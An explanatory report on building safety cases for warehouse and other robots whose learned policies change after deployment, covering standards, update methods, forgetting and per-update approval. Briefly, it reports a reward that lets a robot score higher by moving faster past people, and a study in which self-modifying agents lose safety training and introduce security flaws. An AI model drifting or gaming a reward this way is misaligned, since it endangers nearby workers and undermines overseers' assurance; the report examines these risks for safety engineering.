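# Physical AI and safety cases for robots that adapt after deployment

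## Safety cases and how robots have been certified

Physical AI is artificial intelligence that senses the physical world and acts in it through a machine, such as a robot or a vehicle. The engineering consultancy Exponent (2026) lists automated vehicles, industrial and service robots, medical systems and mining machinery among the uses of physical AI. In many newer machines, a learned policy does work that programmers used to do by hand. A learned policy is a trained model that turns sensor data, such as camera images and joint positions, into motor commands many times a second. Developers train the model through examples or practice, and it then generates the motion for a particular box on a particular shelf without anyone programming that motion.

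Before a machine that can injure people is put to use, someone has to show that it is safe enough. One established way is a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces the practice to three British disasters: the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. The method has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

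Safety cases have usually described machines that do not change after assessment, and industrial robots are certified on the same assumption. Robots that run learned policies can change after deployment, either because the developer updates their software or because they adapt on their own. This makes it hard to say what a safety case can still establish about such a robot, and with what evidence.

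### The parts of a safety case

In a safety case for a robot arm that stacks boxes on pallets behind a fence, the claim might be that the cell (the arm, its fence and its controls) is acceptably safe for the people who work around it. The evidence might include a test report showing that the arm stops when someone opens the gate. An argument has to connect the evidence to the claim, in this case that the gate is the only way for a worker to reach the moving arm. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of some object, evidence as an artefact that establishes trustworthy facts, and an argument as the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim.

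The argument is the easiest part of a safety case to leave out. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the "safety argumentation", which is the reasoning itself, from the safety case, which also includes all the documents the reasoning refers to. The paper makes this distinction because developers of automated vehicles can no longer justify a release just by collecting the test reports and analyses produced during development, and now also need to explain how each document bears on the risk.

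Two further parts, context and assumptions, limit what the claim means. Context defines the claim's scope, which here is this arm, this fence, boxes of up to 20 kilograms and trained staff. An assumption is a statement the author makes without support, for instance that maintenance workers always lock off the power before they climb inside.

Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) puts each claim, called a "goal", in a rectangle. A parallelogram holds a strategy, which briefly describes how smaller claims together support a larger one. A circle holds a reference to an item of evidence. Context goes in a box with rounded ends. Assumptions go in ovals marked A, and justifications, which explain why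 a claim or strategy is included, go in ovals marked J. Arrows with solid heads lead from each claim to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads lead to its context and assumptions. The notation does not allow loops, so no claim can end up supporting itself.

In GSN, an assumption attached to a claim applies to the entire argument beneath that claim, whereas a justification applies only to the element it is attached to. This matters for robots that change, because if an assumption at the top of the diagram turns out to be false, every branch below it needs to be reviewed. The standard also warns that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true.

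### Validity under UL 4600

UL 4600 is an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, and it is the most developed set of rules about safety cases for machines of this kind. Its subject is the quality of the argument. "We're not standardizing the product," Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University told Mobility Engineering, in *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), contains criteria for judging a finished safety case and leaves the developer free to choose the process that leads to it, although some items are compulsory, such as a log of hazards. Loba and colleagues count this as a gap, since a developer who wants to know how to build the argument gets neither a procedure nor structural requirements from the standard. (Ready-made argument templates exist elsewhere,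 among them the University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments*.)

UL 4600 requires the argument that a system is safe for a stated use and setting to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid". *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) gives its own definition of "valid": an argument is valid if its premises give enough confidence that the conclusion is true. A valid argument is sound if its premises are also true. The definition requires enough confidence, rather than the certainty of deductive logic, because safety arguments are mostly inductive. For example, a thousand successful stops make it likely that the next one will succeed, but don't prove it.

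The difference between a valid argument and a sound one matters when a robot's policy changes. Suppose that a policy dropped no boxes in 10,000 test lifts, that the warehouse resembles the test site, and that the warehouse robot runs the tested policy. It is reasonable to infer that the robot will rarely drop boxes there, so the argument is valid. If the developer then installs a new policy, the argument is still valid but no longer sound, because the premise that the robot runs the tested policy is now false. The written argument has not changed, so a reviewer who checks only the reasoning will find nothing wrong.

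Under the same standard, an item is safe when the risk that remains after all protective measures is acceptable "as defined by the safety case" (Koopman and Widen, 2024, *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*). Risk combines the probability of a loss with its severity, and a loss can be damage to property or the environment as well as an injury. The definition applies to the item's overall risk, whereas car makers have tended to check hazards one at a time. Whoever writes the safety case decides how much risk is acceptable, and Koopman and Widen point out that this gives the writer a lot of latitude. Readers therefore need to find the threshold in the safety case to know what "safe" means.

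An "item" in UL 4600 includes the infrastructure and services on which the vehicle's safety depends. The third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), still covers only vehicles, and UL describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient. A maker of warehouse robots can use the vocabulary and many of the prompts, but cannot assume that the list of prompts suits its robots.

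### The traditional argument for an industrial robot

Industrial robots, by contrast, usually reach the factory with a risk assessment and a declaration that they conform to certain standards, but no document titled "safety case". These documents still contain the reasoning of a safety case, and it can be set out in the same form.

Certification starts from a robot's known motions. A programmer teaches the arm a series of points and the arm repeats the path, so engineers can measure how far it reaches, how fast it moves and how long it takes to stop. They use these facts to list hazards, such as a worker being trapped against a post, a box falling, or the arm starting while somebody is inside the fence.

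Engineers then rank the failures. In one common method, which *Standards and Safety* (Dassa, 2026) describes for equipment at the physics laboratory CERN, they score each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores. In Dassa's example, each score runs from 1 to 4, and a product above 8 or any single score of 4 calls for further measures. Dassa cautions that the products can be compared only within one analysis. They also depend on someone's estimate, made at design time, of how often the machine will fail in a particular way.

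European rules for pressure equipment, which Dassa quotes, put the remedies in a fixed order: removing the hazard if possible, protecting people from it if not, and warning them about whatever hazard remains. Robot engineers follow much the same order. For the palletising arm, protection means a fence and a gate with an interlock, a switch that stops the arm when the gate opens.

Where people have to work close to a robot, a speed and separation limit can replace a fence. A laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest person, and the controls must stop the robot before it can reach that person. The minimum distance includes how far the person walks while the robot reacts and brakes, how far the robot travels before its brakes act, how far it travels while braking, and a margin for measurement error. If a person walks at 1.6 metres a second and the robot moves towards them at 1 metre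 a second, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a braking time of 0.3 seconds, the first three distances are 0.64, 0.10 and 0.15 metres, or 0.89 metres before the margin. If the robot moves at 2 metres a second and brakes equally hard, the total rises to 1.92 metres, so a distance calculated for the lower speed would be too short.

ISO 10218 is the international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot, and part 2 covers the complete application, including tools, fences and layout. The 2025 edition replaced the 2011 edition and added detailed requirements for robots that share space with people, which were previously in a separate technical specification. The American counterpart was published the same year. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *New U.S. Standard Sets Benchmark for Industrial Robot Safety* (2025) called it the first major update in more than a decade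 and noted new provisions on cybersecurity.

When the European Commission lists a standard as "harmonised" with a directive, a manufacturer who follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements, as Dassa explains for pressure vessels. The safety argument can then be short, claiming only that the standard is adequate and that the robot conforms to it. Loba and colleagues would keep this argument separate from the one about risk, which is sensible because a robot can meet every clause of a standard written for a different kind of machine.

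### What performance level d covers

An interlock protects nobody if it fails, so the argument needs a further step about the reliability of the protective controls. Engineers call each protective action a safety function. On an industrial robot the main ones are:

- the emergency stop, and the protective stop that a gate switch or a scanner triggers
- monitoring of speed, and confirmation that a stopped robot stays still
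- limits on how far each joint, or the arm as a whole, may travel
- the enabling switch that a programmer must hold while working near the arm
- for robots without fences, monitoring of separation distance or limits on contact force.

ISO 13849, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades such functions from performance level a, the lowest, to e. Each level corresponds to a range for the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour, where "dangerous" means that the function would not act when needed. For level d, the usual requirement for the functions that protect people from industrial robots, the range is

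10⁻⁷ ≤ probability of dangerous failure per hour < 10⁻⁶,

or between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 1 million. Designers calculate the figure. They take the expected life of the components, the share of faults that the system detects by itself, the protection against one cause disabling two channels at once, and the architecture of the circuit, which at this level commonly has two channels so that a single fault does not disable the function. They must also guard against design errors, including errors in the safety software.

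None of this measures the safety of a learned policy. The calculation estimates whether the stop circuit will work when triggered, and it leaves out the possibility that a policy running exactly as trained will choose a bad motion. For example, a robot might grip a damp carton the way it grips dry ones and drop it on someone's foot, even though the scanner, brakes and emergency stop all work correctly.

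Car engineers ran into the same limit earlier. Their functional safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with harm from malfunctions, and Koopman and Widen observe that this approach assumes a system will be safe if it perfectly implements its design intent. They needed a second standard, ISO 21448, for cases where the specification has a gap or the technology is not good enough for the situation. Exponent applies the distinction to physical AI and adds a third category for risks specific to AI, such as biased data and variable model behaviour. Its example is a mobile robot that developers have validated for a mapped warehouse aisle with the expected lighting, floors and traffic, but not for the loading dock.

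Nearly every rated function also ends in a stop, on the assumption that a stationary robot is harmless. That assumption mostly holds behind a fence but has held less well on public streets. Koopman and Widen cite 74 reports from the San Francisco fire department of robotaxis interfering with its work, and note that a vehicle may cause this kind of trouble by immobilising itself to avoid a crash. In a warehouse, a stopped robot can block an emergency exit.

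### The machine assessed and the machine in use

Every step of the traditional argument assumes that the machine in use is the machine the assessors examined, though engineers seldom write this down. The measured stopping distance and the hazard scores apply only to a particular arm with particular software at a particular top speed. Lee and colleagues describe classical safety cases as dependent on predictability, meaning that the same inputs produce the same outputs, and on a justification that stays largely fixed from validation until the next design change. Koopman and Widen find that car makers similarly presume a vehicle is safe when it is released into series production, and treat any later safety defect as the result of faulty development or manufacture.

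Safety engineers could fairly object that their doctrine never required a machine to stay unchanged. Feakins and colleagues insist that a safety case is a "through-life document", which its owners maintain from the start of development until decommissioning. They recall complaints from 2008 about "shelf-ware", cases that nobody opens after approval. ISO 26262 also includes a plan for maintaining the safety case when the system changes, as Wagner and Carlan note. The assumption that a machine won't change therefore comes more from practice than from theory. That practice worked reasonably well because changes were infrequent and a person decided on each one. An engineer who reprogrammed the palletising arm knew that it had changed and could reopen its safety case.

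A learned policy weakens both conditions. Updates can be frequent, and some changes happen on the robot without anyone deciding to make them. Wagner and Carlan warn that an argument that no longer matches the system gives "a false sense of system safety". This is arguably worse than having no argument, because people will rely on the outdated one.

### Five hundred warehouse robots

In a hypothetical example, a company runs 500 mobile robots with arms, which carry boxes among warehouse workers for 16 hours a day. They all use the same learned policy, which the developer replaces every four weeks. Each robot also tunes its own grip and speed as it works, so one that handles mostly heavy cartons will eventually behave a little differently from one that handles padded envelopes. ISO 10218 would apply to the arms, and standards for driverless trucks would apply to the wheeled bases.

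The fleet works 8,000 robot-hours a day, which comes to 224,000 over the life of one policy version and 2.92 million in a year without holidays. At performance level d, a single safety function would fail dangerously between about 0.3 and 2.9 times a year across the fleet. Such a failure can injure someone only if a person is in the way before the fault is detected. An operator with 500 robots still needs to plan for these failures, even though the rate sounds negligible for one robot.

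The top of the safety case could read as follows.

| Element | Wording |
|---|---|
| Top-level claim | The 500 robots are acceptably safe for carrying boxes among warehouse workers. |
| Context | The assessed warehouses, with dry and level floors, boxes of up to 15 kilograms and trained staff. |
| Supporting claim 1 | Whatever the learned policy commands, the rated safety functions keep each robot within its limits on speed, force and distance from people. |
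| Supporting claim 2 | Within those limits, the learned policy on each robot creates other hazards, such as a dropped box or a blocked exit, no more often than the safety case allows. |
| Assumption | The software, learned policy and settings on each robot are the ones that the assessors examined. |

The first supporting claim is close to the traditional argument, and because it is worded with "whatever," it remains true after most changes to the policy. A robot that learns to drive faster, for example, must still obey a speed limit it cannot alter. But the claim does not cover every change. If the robot has also learned to hold boxes more loosely, a hard protective stop that prevents a collision with one worker may throw the box onto another.

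The evidence for the second supporting claim is a record of how a particular policy behaved in tests and at work, not rated hardware. That record applies to the robots on the floor only if the assumption in the last row holds. The first update, four weeks after approval, makes the assumption false for all 500 robots at once. The tuning of grip and speed differs from robot to robot and may have made the assumption false earlier on some of them, but the company will not know which ones unless it logs those settings.

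## How a robot's behaviour changes after deployment

In the warehouse example, the developer replaces the learned policy every four weeks, and each robot tunes its own grip and speed in between. A robot's behaviour can also change while its policy stays the same, because it has stored new memories or its gripper pads have worn smooth. Most changes of this kind do not change the version number, so an operator who tracks only versions will miss them.

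### Five kinds of change

A policy's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it turns sensor data into motion. A policy is frozen if its weights no longer change. On-board learning changes a robot's weights or settings while it is in service, without a new release from the developer. In a fleet update, the developer sends a new software or model version to many robots at once.

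| Kind of change | What changes | How fast | Who decides | Does the version number show it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy in a new situation | Only the task or the surroundings | At once | Whoever assigns the task, or nobody | No |
| Frozen policy with new memory or instructions | Stored memories, or the wording of a command | Seconds to weeks | Users, and the rules for what the robot stores | No |
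| On-board learning | Some of the robot's own weights or settings | Minutes to hours | A training algorithm, within limits that the developer set | Only if each robot numbers its own changes |
| Fleet update | The policy on every robot | One installation, often after weeks of data collection | The developer | Yes |
| Unchanged policy, changed surroundings or body | Floors, lighting, worn or replaced parts | Minutes for a new gripper, years for wear | Maintenance staff, the building's owner, or nobody | No |

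After a fleet update, the operator can tell from the version number that the policy is new, but still has to find out how the robot now moves.

### Frozen policies on untested tasks

A frozen policy used to be fairly predictable because it could do little beyond the task it was trained for, but robot foundation models have changed that. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) defines such a model by its "generalist core", meaning that people can adapt it to varied tasks, settings and robot bodies with little engineering or retraining. A prominent type is the vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written command into motor commands.

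Physical Intelligence, a robotics start-up, reports in *π0.7* (2026) that its frozen model can carry out tasks absent from its training data, such as using unfamiliar kitchen appliances. The model also folded laundry on a robot for which the company had no laundry data. ForkLog's *Former Google Engineers Unveil AI for Robots with Untrained Skills* identifies that robot as a UR5e arm. Ashwin Balakrishna, a researcher at the company, says in BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence, a Hot Robotics Startup* that he could once guess what a model would do from its data, but that the last few months had "genuinely surprised" him.

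These are the company's own results, but the surprise matters for a safety case even if the successes prove inconsistent. If developers cannot predict from the training data what a model will attempt, assessors cannot use that data to define the robot's operating domain, the set of places, conditions and tasks they have assessed it for. A worker can take the robot outside that domain with a one-sentence instruction. An older robot would probably have done nothing useful in response, but one with a foundation model may make a plausible attempt.

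### Which changes count as adaptive

A robot's behaviour is adaptive if, in the same situation, it can differ from the behaviour that assessors examined before deployment. "Situation" here means the task, including the command, and the surroundings, but not the contents of the robot's memory or the condition of its body. "Behaviour" has to mean the pattern over many attempts, because some policies generate each motion from random noise and can move slightly differently on two identical attempts without having changed. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes one such policy.

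A robot with fixed weights can still adapt if it remembers corrections. Suppose it used to lift a certain tub by the rim, and last week a worker told it to support the base. This week it supports the base, although the task, the surroundings and its weights are the same. Physical Intelligence moved in this direction in March 2026, when it announced models with short-term and long-term memory for tasks that last longer than ten minutes. If a robot clears its memory after every task, it returns to its assessed behaviour each time, and assessors can test the range of things the memory may hold. That range is much harder to cover when memory lasts for weeks.

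Moving a policy to a different arm creates a different robot, so calling this adaptation would be misleading. The UR5e that folded laundry ran the same model as other robots, but a different arm has its own reach, weight and stopping distance. Nobody has assessed the new robot's behaviour yet, so there is no baseline to compare it with. It needs its own assessment, whatever the policy's version number. How much of the old evidence still applies is an open problem, and *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) lists revalidation for new robot bodies among its research directions.

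Wear is different because the robot is still the one that the assessors examined. If its gripper pads have worn smooth, the same command now lets a box slip, so by this definition the behaviour is adaptive even though the robot has learned nothing. That stretches the ordinary sense of "adaptive", but the test record is as out of date as it would be after retraining. A newly polished floor and an untested task given to a frozen policy are new situations. The safety case doesn't cover them, but the robot hasn't changed. The boundary between a changed robot and a new one isn't sharp. A new gripper lies somewhere between worn pads and a new arm, so someone has to decide in advance which replacements make a new robot.

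### How π∗0.6 learns from experience

Physical Intelligence's π∗0.6, released in November 2025, learns from its own attempts at a task. The learning happens in batches, away from the robot's controls:

1. Developers train a general model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots, then fine-tune it on demonstrations of one task, such as assembling a cardboard box.
2. Robots attempt the task hundreds of times. People label each attempt as a success or a failure, and on some attempts an expert takes over by remote control to correct a mistake.
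3. The developers train a second model, the value function, to judge from the camera images how many more time steps the robot needs to finish.
4. They use the value function to mark each recorded action as better or worse than expected.
5. They retrain the policy on all the recordings, marks included, and put the new version on the robots. The cycle can then start again from the second step.

The marking works through a reward and a quantity called the advantage. Each time step costs 1 point, a success adds nothing, and a failure costs a large fixed penalty. If V is the value function's estimate of the points still to come, the advantage of an action over the next N steps is

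advantage = (reward over the next N steps) + V(after N steps) − V(now).

Suppose a robot folding a shirt has an estimated 100 steps to go, so V is −100. Fifty steps later, the estimate is 30 steps. The advantage is −50 − 30 + 100 = 20, so the robot is 20 steps ahead of expectation. If it had dropped a sleeve and still had 90 steps to go, the advantage would be −40. During training, actions whose advantage is above a threshold for the task get the text "Advantage: positive" as an extra input, and the others get "Advantage: negative". The policy can still learn from bad attempts because it associates them with the negative label. When the robot is in service, the developers supply the positive text. Expert corrections always count as positive, which Amin and colleagues consider reasonable if experts always correct well.

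Practice more than doubled successes per hour for making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model trained only on demonstrations of the task. On T-shirts and shorts, successes per hour rose by 50% after two rounds of 300 attempts each. For boxes, each round used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections. In another test, robots learned to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, and their success rate reached 97% after two rounds of 600 attempts. The company also ran the espresso robot for 13 hours straight and used robots to assemble boxes for real packaging in a factory.

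The reward counts only time and success, which matters more to a safety case than these totals do. Force on a person's hand or distance from a passer-by affects the reward only if the people who label the attempts consider it, so a policy can score higher by moving faster past someone. Training improves the success rate, but Kim and colleagues warn against treating task success as direct evidence of safety.

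Each round also starts again from the original general model, because Amin and colleagues found that this helped to avoid drift over several rounds. Version 3 is therefore trained from the original model rather than from version 2, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that the two versions behave alike on a task or in a corner case that the new data did not cover. Performance can also change unevenly from round to round. In box assembly, the first round raised the success rate but lowered the number of boxes per hour, and output reached twice the starting level only after the second round.

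### Learning on the robot itself

A model with billions of weights takes too long to retrain between attempts. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (March 2026) avoids this by freezing the large model and training two small networks beside it on the robot. The large model condenses what it has extracted from the camera images into a short summary, which the company calls the RL token (for reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward). It also outputs a short sequence of movements. One small network, the actor, edits this sequence, and the other, the critic, estimates how likely the edited version is to succeed. The small networks update hundreds of times a second, and a person labels each attempt a success or failure.

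In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues tested the method on four precision tasks: driving a tiny screw, fastening a zip tie, and plugging in a charger and an Ethernet cable. The success rate on the screw task rose from 20% to 65%. The Ethernet task needed only 15 minutes of robot data, within two hours of training overall, and the median attempt fell from 228 time steps to 66. The median for humans operating the robot by remote control was 146. Half of the trained robot's attempts were faster than any human demonstration in the data.

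So the robot was moving in a way that nobody had ever shown it, after an afternoon's practice. Xu and colleagues do restrain the actor, by penalising it for departing from the large model's proposal:

loss = −(critic's estimate) + β × (distance from the proposal)².

Training minimises this loss, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty discourages unusual movements but doesn't limit them, because a large enough gain in the critic's estimate will outweigh it. It also measures distance from another learned model's output, which may itself be unsafe. A safety case could cite the penalty as a reason to expect modest changes, but would need a separate control to show that the robot stays within a given speed or force.

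Other groups have used different methods to make robots learn on hardware. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, September 2026), a survey, describes a four-legged robot that learned to roll over, stand and walk in about an hour, then learned to withstand pushes in another ten minutes. Another system reached 100% success on dexterous arm tasks within one to two and a half hours, but it relied heavily on human corrections. Without them, success fell to 49%, even with ten times as many demonstrations. To keep risky practice off the physical robot, a third approach has a humanoid scan the terrain ahead, rebuild it in simulation and retrain there, all in under ten minutes.

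### What products in service do

The clearest account of a commercial robot changing after deployment describes central learning, in which the developer trains a new model and sends it to the robots. Weave, which ships laundry-folding robots to customers, worked with Physical Intelligence on the model that runs them. Physical Intelligence reported in February 2026 that adding Weave's data to the general model's training cut repeated missed grasps by 42% and human interventions by 50% per load of laundry. These figures come from the companies involved and measure folding failures, not injuries or near misses.

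Evidence for on-board learning comes mostly from experiments. Physical Intelligence describes a future possibility when it says its small-network method "could even run directly during deployment". Kube and colleagues list robust online adaptation among the abilities that today's foundation models still need to reach the next level. They also checked 324 models against 149 criteria for industrial use, using a language model to help judge them, and found that even the best met only a fraction of the criteria. Nguyen and colleagues describe most humanoid systems as frozen once deployed. This evidence doesn't rule out products that already tune some of their settings in service, as the hypothetical warehouse robots do. To find out, an operator has to ask the manufacturer which values can change on the robot and whether the robot logs them.

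Operators are also beginning to do part of the developer's job. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence opened a test version of a service that lets customers upload their own data, fine-tune a model, and run it from the cloud on their robots. Two customers with identical arms may therefore end up with different policies. When the model runs in the cloud, it can be changed without installing anything on the robot, so the robot's software version may stay the same.

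### Losing old skills

Retraining can make a policy worse at a task it used to do well. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it happens because new training changes weights that the old skill also depends on.

In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues describe SkillsCrafter, a system that taught a robot policy 18 manipulation skills. Its designers froze the main model and gave each new skill a small add-on set of weights. They also constrained part of each add-on to avoid overwriting what earlier skills had stored. The policy reached an average success rate of 52.0%, with 16.0% forgetting, while the strongest comparable method reached 50.0%, with 20.8% forgetting. Thus a system built to protect old skills still lost a substantial part of them as it gained new ones. Such loss isn't universal, since the survey also describes a system with a forgetting score of 0.0 across ten tasks.

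An average over skills can hide the loss that matters for a safety case. The survey proposes a forgetting rate, which is the average drop from each skill's best past score to its present score. If one skill out of 18 falls from 90% to zero and the others hold steady, the forgetting rate is only 5 percentage points. That skill might be setting a box down gently when a person steps close. A warehouse robot seldom has to do this, so it appears rarely in the data from service. An update could improve the robot's daily performance figures while removing this skill.

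Some forgetting is necessary, though. A robot with a new gripper should discard what it learned about the old one. Nguyen and colleagues therefore want to protect a chosen list of safety-critical skills and let the rest change. They know of no humanoid system that enforces such a rule.

### The update as the unit of approval

The survey describes a robot's state as five components: its policy, its perception, its memory, its way of planning tasks, and its software's model of its own body. Self-evolution means a lasting change to any of these that comes from the robot's experience and that the robot has some part in initiating. The survey sorts the methods into four groups, in increasing order of autonomy:

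- self-learning, in which the robot picks up new skills from experience
- self-adaptation, in which it responds to a change in its surroundings, its body or its users
- self-optimisation, in which it improves what it already does
- self-generation, in which it creates its own practice data, tasks or rewards.

The methods in the literature are less autonomous than these names suggest. Of the 32 representative methods in the survey's table, 18 are labelled "passive", meaning that people supply the data or start the change, and only 8 learn online. The grouping is also less useful to operators than to researchers, because it does not distinguish a change made on one robot from a release sent to all of them.

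Nguyen and colleagues argue that approval should apply to each update. Assessors have traditionally approved the machine, and runtime safeguards check each action, but a self-evolving robot keeps producing new behaviour. Existing robot standards offer no clear way to recertify it as it changes. There is also no agreed way to audit a change afterwards, so it is unclear who should be held responsible for an injury.

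In support, the survey cites a study of "misevolution" in software agents, programs that modify themselves while carrying out tasks on a computer. According to the survey, the study found that risk can build up through an agent's model, memory, tools and workflows, even when the agent runs on a strong foundation model. Safety training can wear off as an agent accumulates memories it has created, and agents can introduce security flaws when they write and reuse tools. The evidence comes from software, so applying it to robots is an analogy, but it is a reason to treat a growing memory as a change that needs approval, even when the weights are frozen. The survey adds a fifth route for robots, which is the software's model of the robot's body. If that model no longer matches the real body, every simulated check of a new behaviour starts from false premises.

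The proposed approval process has four gates: an update must be small, pass a test in simulation, avoid weakening any protected skill, and fit what the operator wants. People can still pause the process or restore an earlier version. The survey assembled this scheme from separate lines of research, and nobody has yet demonstrated the whole scheme on a humanoid.

Approving each update is realistic for the warehouse company's 13 fleet releases a year. If each of the 500 robots also made one tuning change a day, there would be 182,500 more updates a year, and only an automatic check could keep up. If that check allowed grip force to fall by 1% a day, a robot could pass it 90 days in a row and end with about 40% of its original grip force. The check therefore has to compare each new state with the one the assessors examined, as well as with the previous day's. Wear on the gripper pads is not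 an update, so this kind of approval process will not catch it unless something also measures the robot's body.

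## The claims that a safety case for an adaptive robot must support

The safety case for the 500 warehouse robots assumed that each robot runs the software, policy and settings that the assessors examined. Updates and tuning soon make that assumption false, so a safety case for robots that adapt must replace it with claims about those changes. The table lists five such claims for a fleet currently running version 7 of its policy. The second claim relies on a safety envelope, the set of states and actions that a robot's independent controls allow, regardless of what its learned policy outputs.

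| Claim | Evidence required | An observation that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Release: version 7 is acceptably safe in its operating domain. | Tests and supervised work with version 7, in conditions that represent the assessed warehouses | In those conditions, robots drop boxes more often than the safety case allows. |
| 2. Envelope: no adaptation can take a robot outside its safety envelope. | Proofs or tests showing that separate controls enforce the limits on speed, force and distance, and that learning cannot alter those controls | A log shows a robot moving at 1.4 metres a second where the limit is 1. |
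| 3. Change: developers test every permitted change well enough to preserve safety. | A list of permitted changes, a test and pass mark for each, and a record of what every robot is running | A change passes its tests and then injures someone, or a robot turns up with settings that nobody tested. |
| 4. Monitoring: measurements show in time when an assumption has failed. | A measurement for each assumption, and trials in which engineers break the assumption on purpose and time the alarm | Workers notice worn gripper pads before the monitoring does. |
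| 5. Stopping: a named person has the authority and the means to stop the fleet. | Written authority, and drills that bring all 500 robots to a safe halt within a set time | In a drill, 12 robots without a network connection carry on working. |

### Why the argument needs all five

The release claim covers only one version. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety for robots with learned policies, warns against assuming that evidence from one configuration remains valid after a material change. It recommends a top-level claim that names the model version, the tools, the operating domain and the people in authority. If the warehouse company words its release claim this way, the claim lapses every four weeks, and sooner on any robot that has tuned itself away from the tested settings.

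The envelope claim can survive an update, but it cannot support the whole safety case. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) favour surrounding a learned component with simpler systems that guard it, because they consider it infeasible at present to understand the component well enough to trust it with serious risks. But a guard can limit only what it can measure. If version 8 grips cartons more loosely to save time, damp cartons can slip while the robot stays within every limit. A guard against this would have to recognise damp cardboard, probably with another learned model. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge the same difficulty with self-driving cars, whose guards have to detect other vehicles, and accept that engineers also need ways to build confidence in the learned components.

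Testing each change would reveal the looser grip if the testers thought of damp cartons. They won't think of everything, and Bloomfield and Rushby regard testing alone as insufficient for anything more than everyday risks. Someone also has to know that a change has happened before they can test it, and gripper pads wear down without going through an approval process. Lee and colleagues point out that a supplier may also update a model outside the system owner's control.

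Monitoring can catch some of what the tests miss, but its speed depends on how many robots share the problem. If each robot makes 30 lifts an hour, the fleet makes 240,000 a day. At one drop per 10,000 lifts, the fleet has 24 drops a day, and an update that tripled the rate would show up within a day. A single robot makes 480 lifts a day. If its own tuning tripled its drop rate, it would go from about one drop every three weeks to one a week, and the company might need months to be sure that anything had changed. Counting drops also can't protect a worker in the path of a swinging arm, because the envelope's controls must act within a fraction of a second.

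Someone must then be able to act on what the monitoring shows. A shift manager who sees the drop count triple needs the authority to halt the fleet without first persuading whoever is responsible for deliveries. The safety case also needs evidence that the robots can halt safely. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that stopping at once can be dangerous for a robot that is balancing or holding something hot or fragile. In the warehouse, a drill would have to check where the robots stop and what they are holding above people's heads.

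Even if all five claims are supported, the total protection may be weaker than it looks because the safeguards could fail together. The same survey cautions against pooling evidence without checking for this. Suppose that the envelope's controls and the monitoring each miss one dangerous approach in 100. If the misses are independent, both fail once in 10,000 approaches. But if half of the envelope's misses come from a dirty scanner that the monitoring also relies on, both fail at least once in 200 approaches, or at least 50 times as often.

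### AMLAS and the learned component

Researchers at the University of York have published templates for parts of this argument. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) divide the work of assuring a single learned component into six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage ends with a pattern, a reusable argument with blanks for the details of a particular system. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the process to the learned pedestrian detector in a car's emergency braking system and reports that AMLAS produces 34 items of evidence.

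The deployment pattern shows how such an argument works in practice. As an example, imagine that the warehouse robots carry a learned detector for damp cartons, which must flag 99% of them before the gripper closes. The pattern breaks the claim down like this:

- The detector still satisfies its safety requirements once it is part of the robot.
  - It satisfies them when the integrated robot runs through a defined set of operating scenarios.
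  - It continues to satisfy them throughout operation.
    - The robot's design copes with the errors that engineers have predicted.
      - Monitoring detects any of those errors that could break a safety requirement.
      - The robot responds acceptably when it does.
    - The behaviour that engineers observe in service continues to satisfy the requirements.

To support the claim about scenarios, engineers install the detector and have the robot handle cartons with damp patches in different places, under warehouse lighting. They must justify their choice of scenarios and, if they simulated any, show that the simulator represents the real robot well enough. Hawkins and colleagues warn that simulators are often poor at handling sensor noise, such as stray reflections.

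The claim about the robot's design starts from a log of predicted errors, which might include a fogged lens or plastic wrap that hides a damp patch. For each entry, engineers show that the robot would notice the problem and respond acceptably, perhaps by setting down a carton that has begun to slip. The guidance gives the example of a pedestrian detector that must be 80% accurate but cannot achieve this on every camera frame, so the car uses the majority result over several consecutive frames. If such a detector were right on 70% of single frames and its errors were independent, the majority over five frames would be right about 84% of the time. But consecutive frames share the same light and dirt on the lens, so the real gain is likely to be smaller, and engineers would have to measure it.

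AMLAS requires developers to repeat the deployment stage for each update and to keep checking the assumptions they made during development, such as good lighting. This supports part of the change claim and part of the monitoring claim. It could be a lot of work for a fleet with 13 releases a year, because rechecking all 34 items each time would mean 442 checks a year. The guidance provides no further pattern for the claim about behaviour observed in service, which matters most once a robot adapts, and refers readers to other York material.

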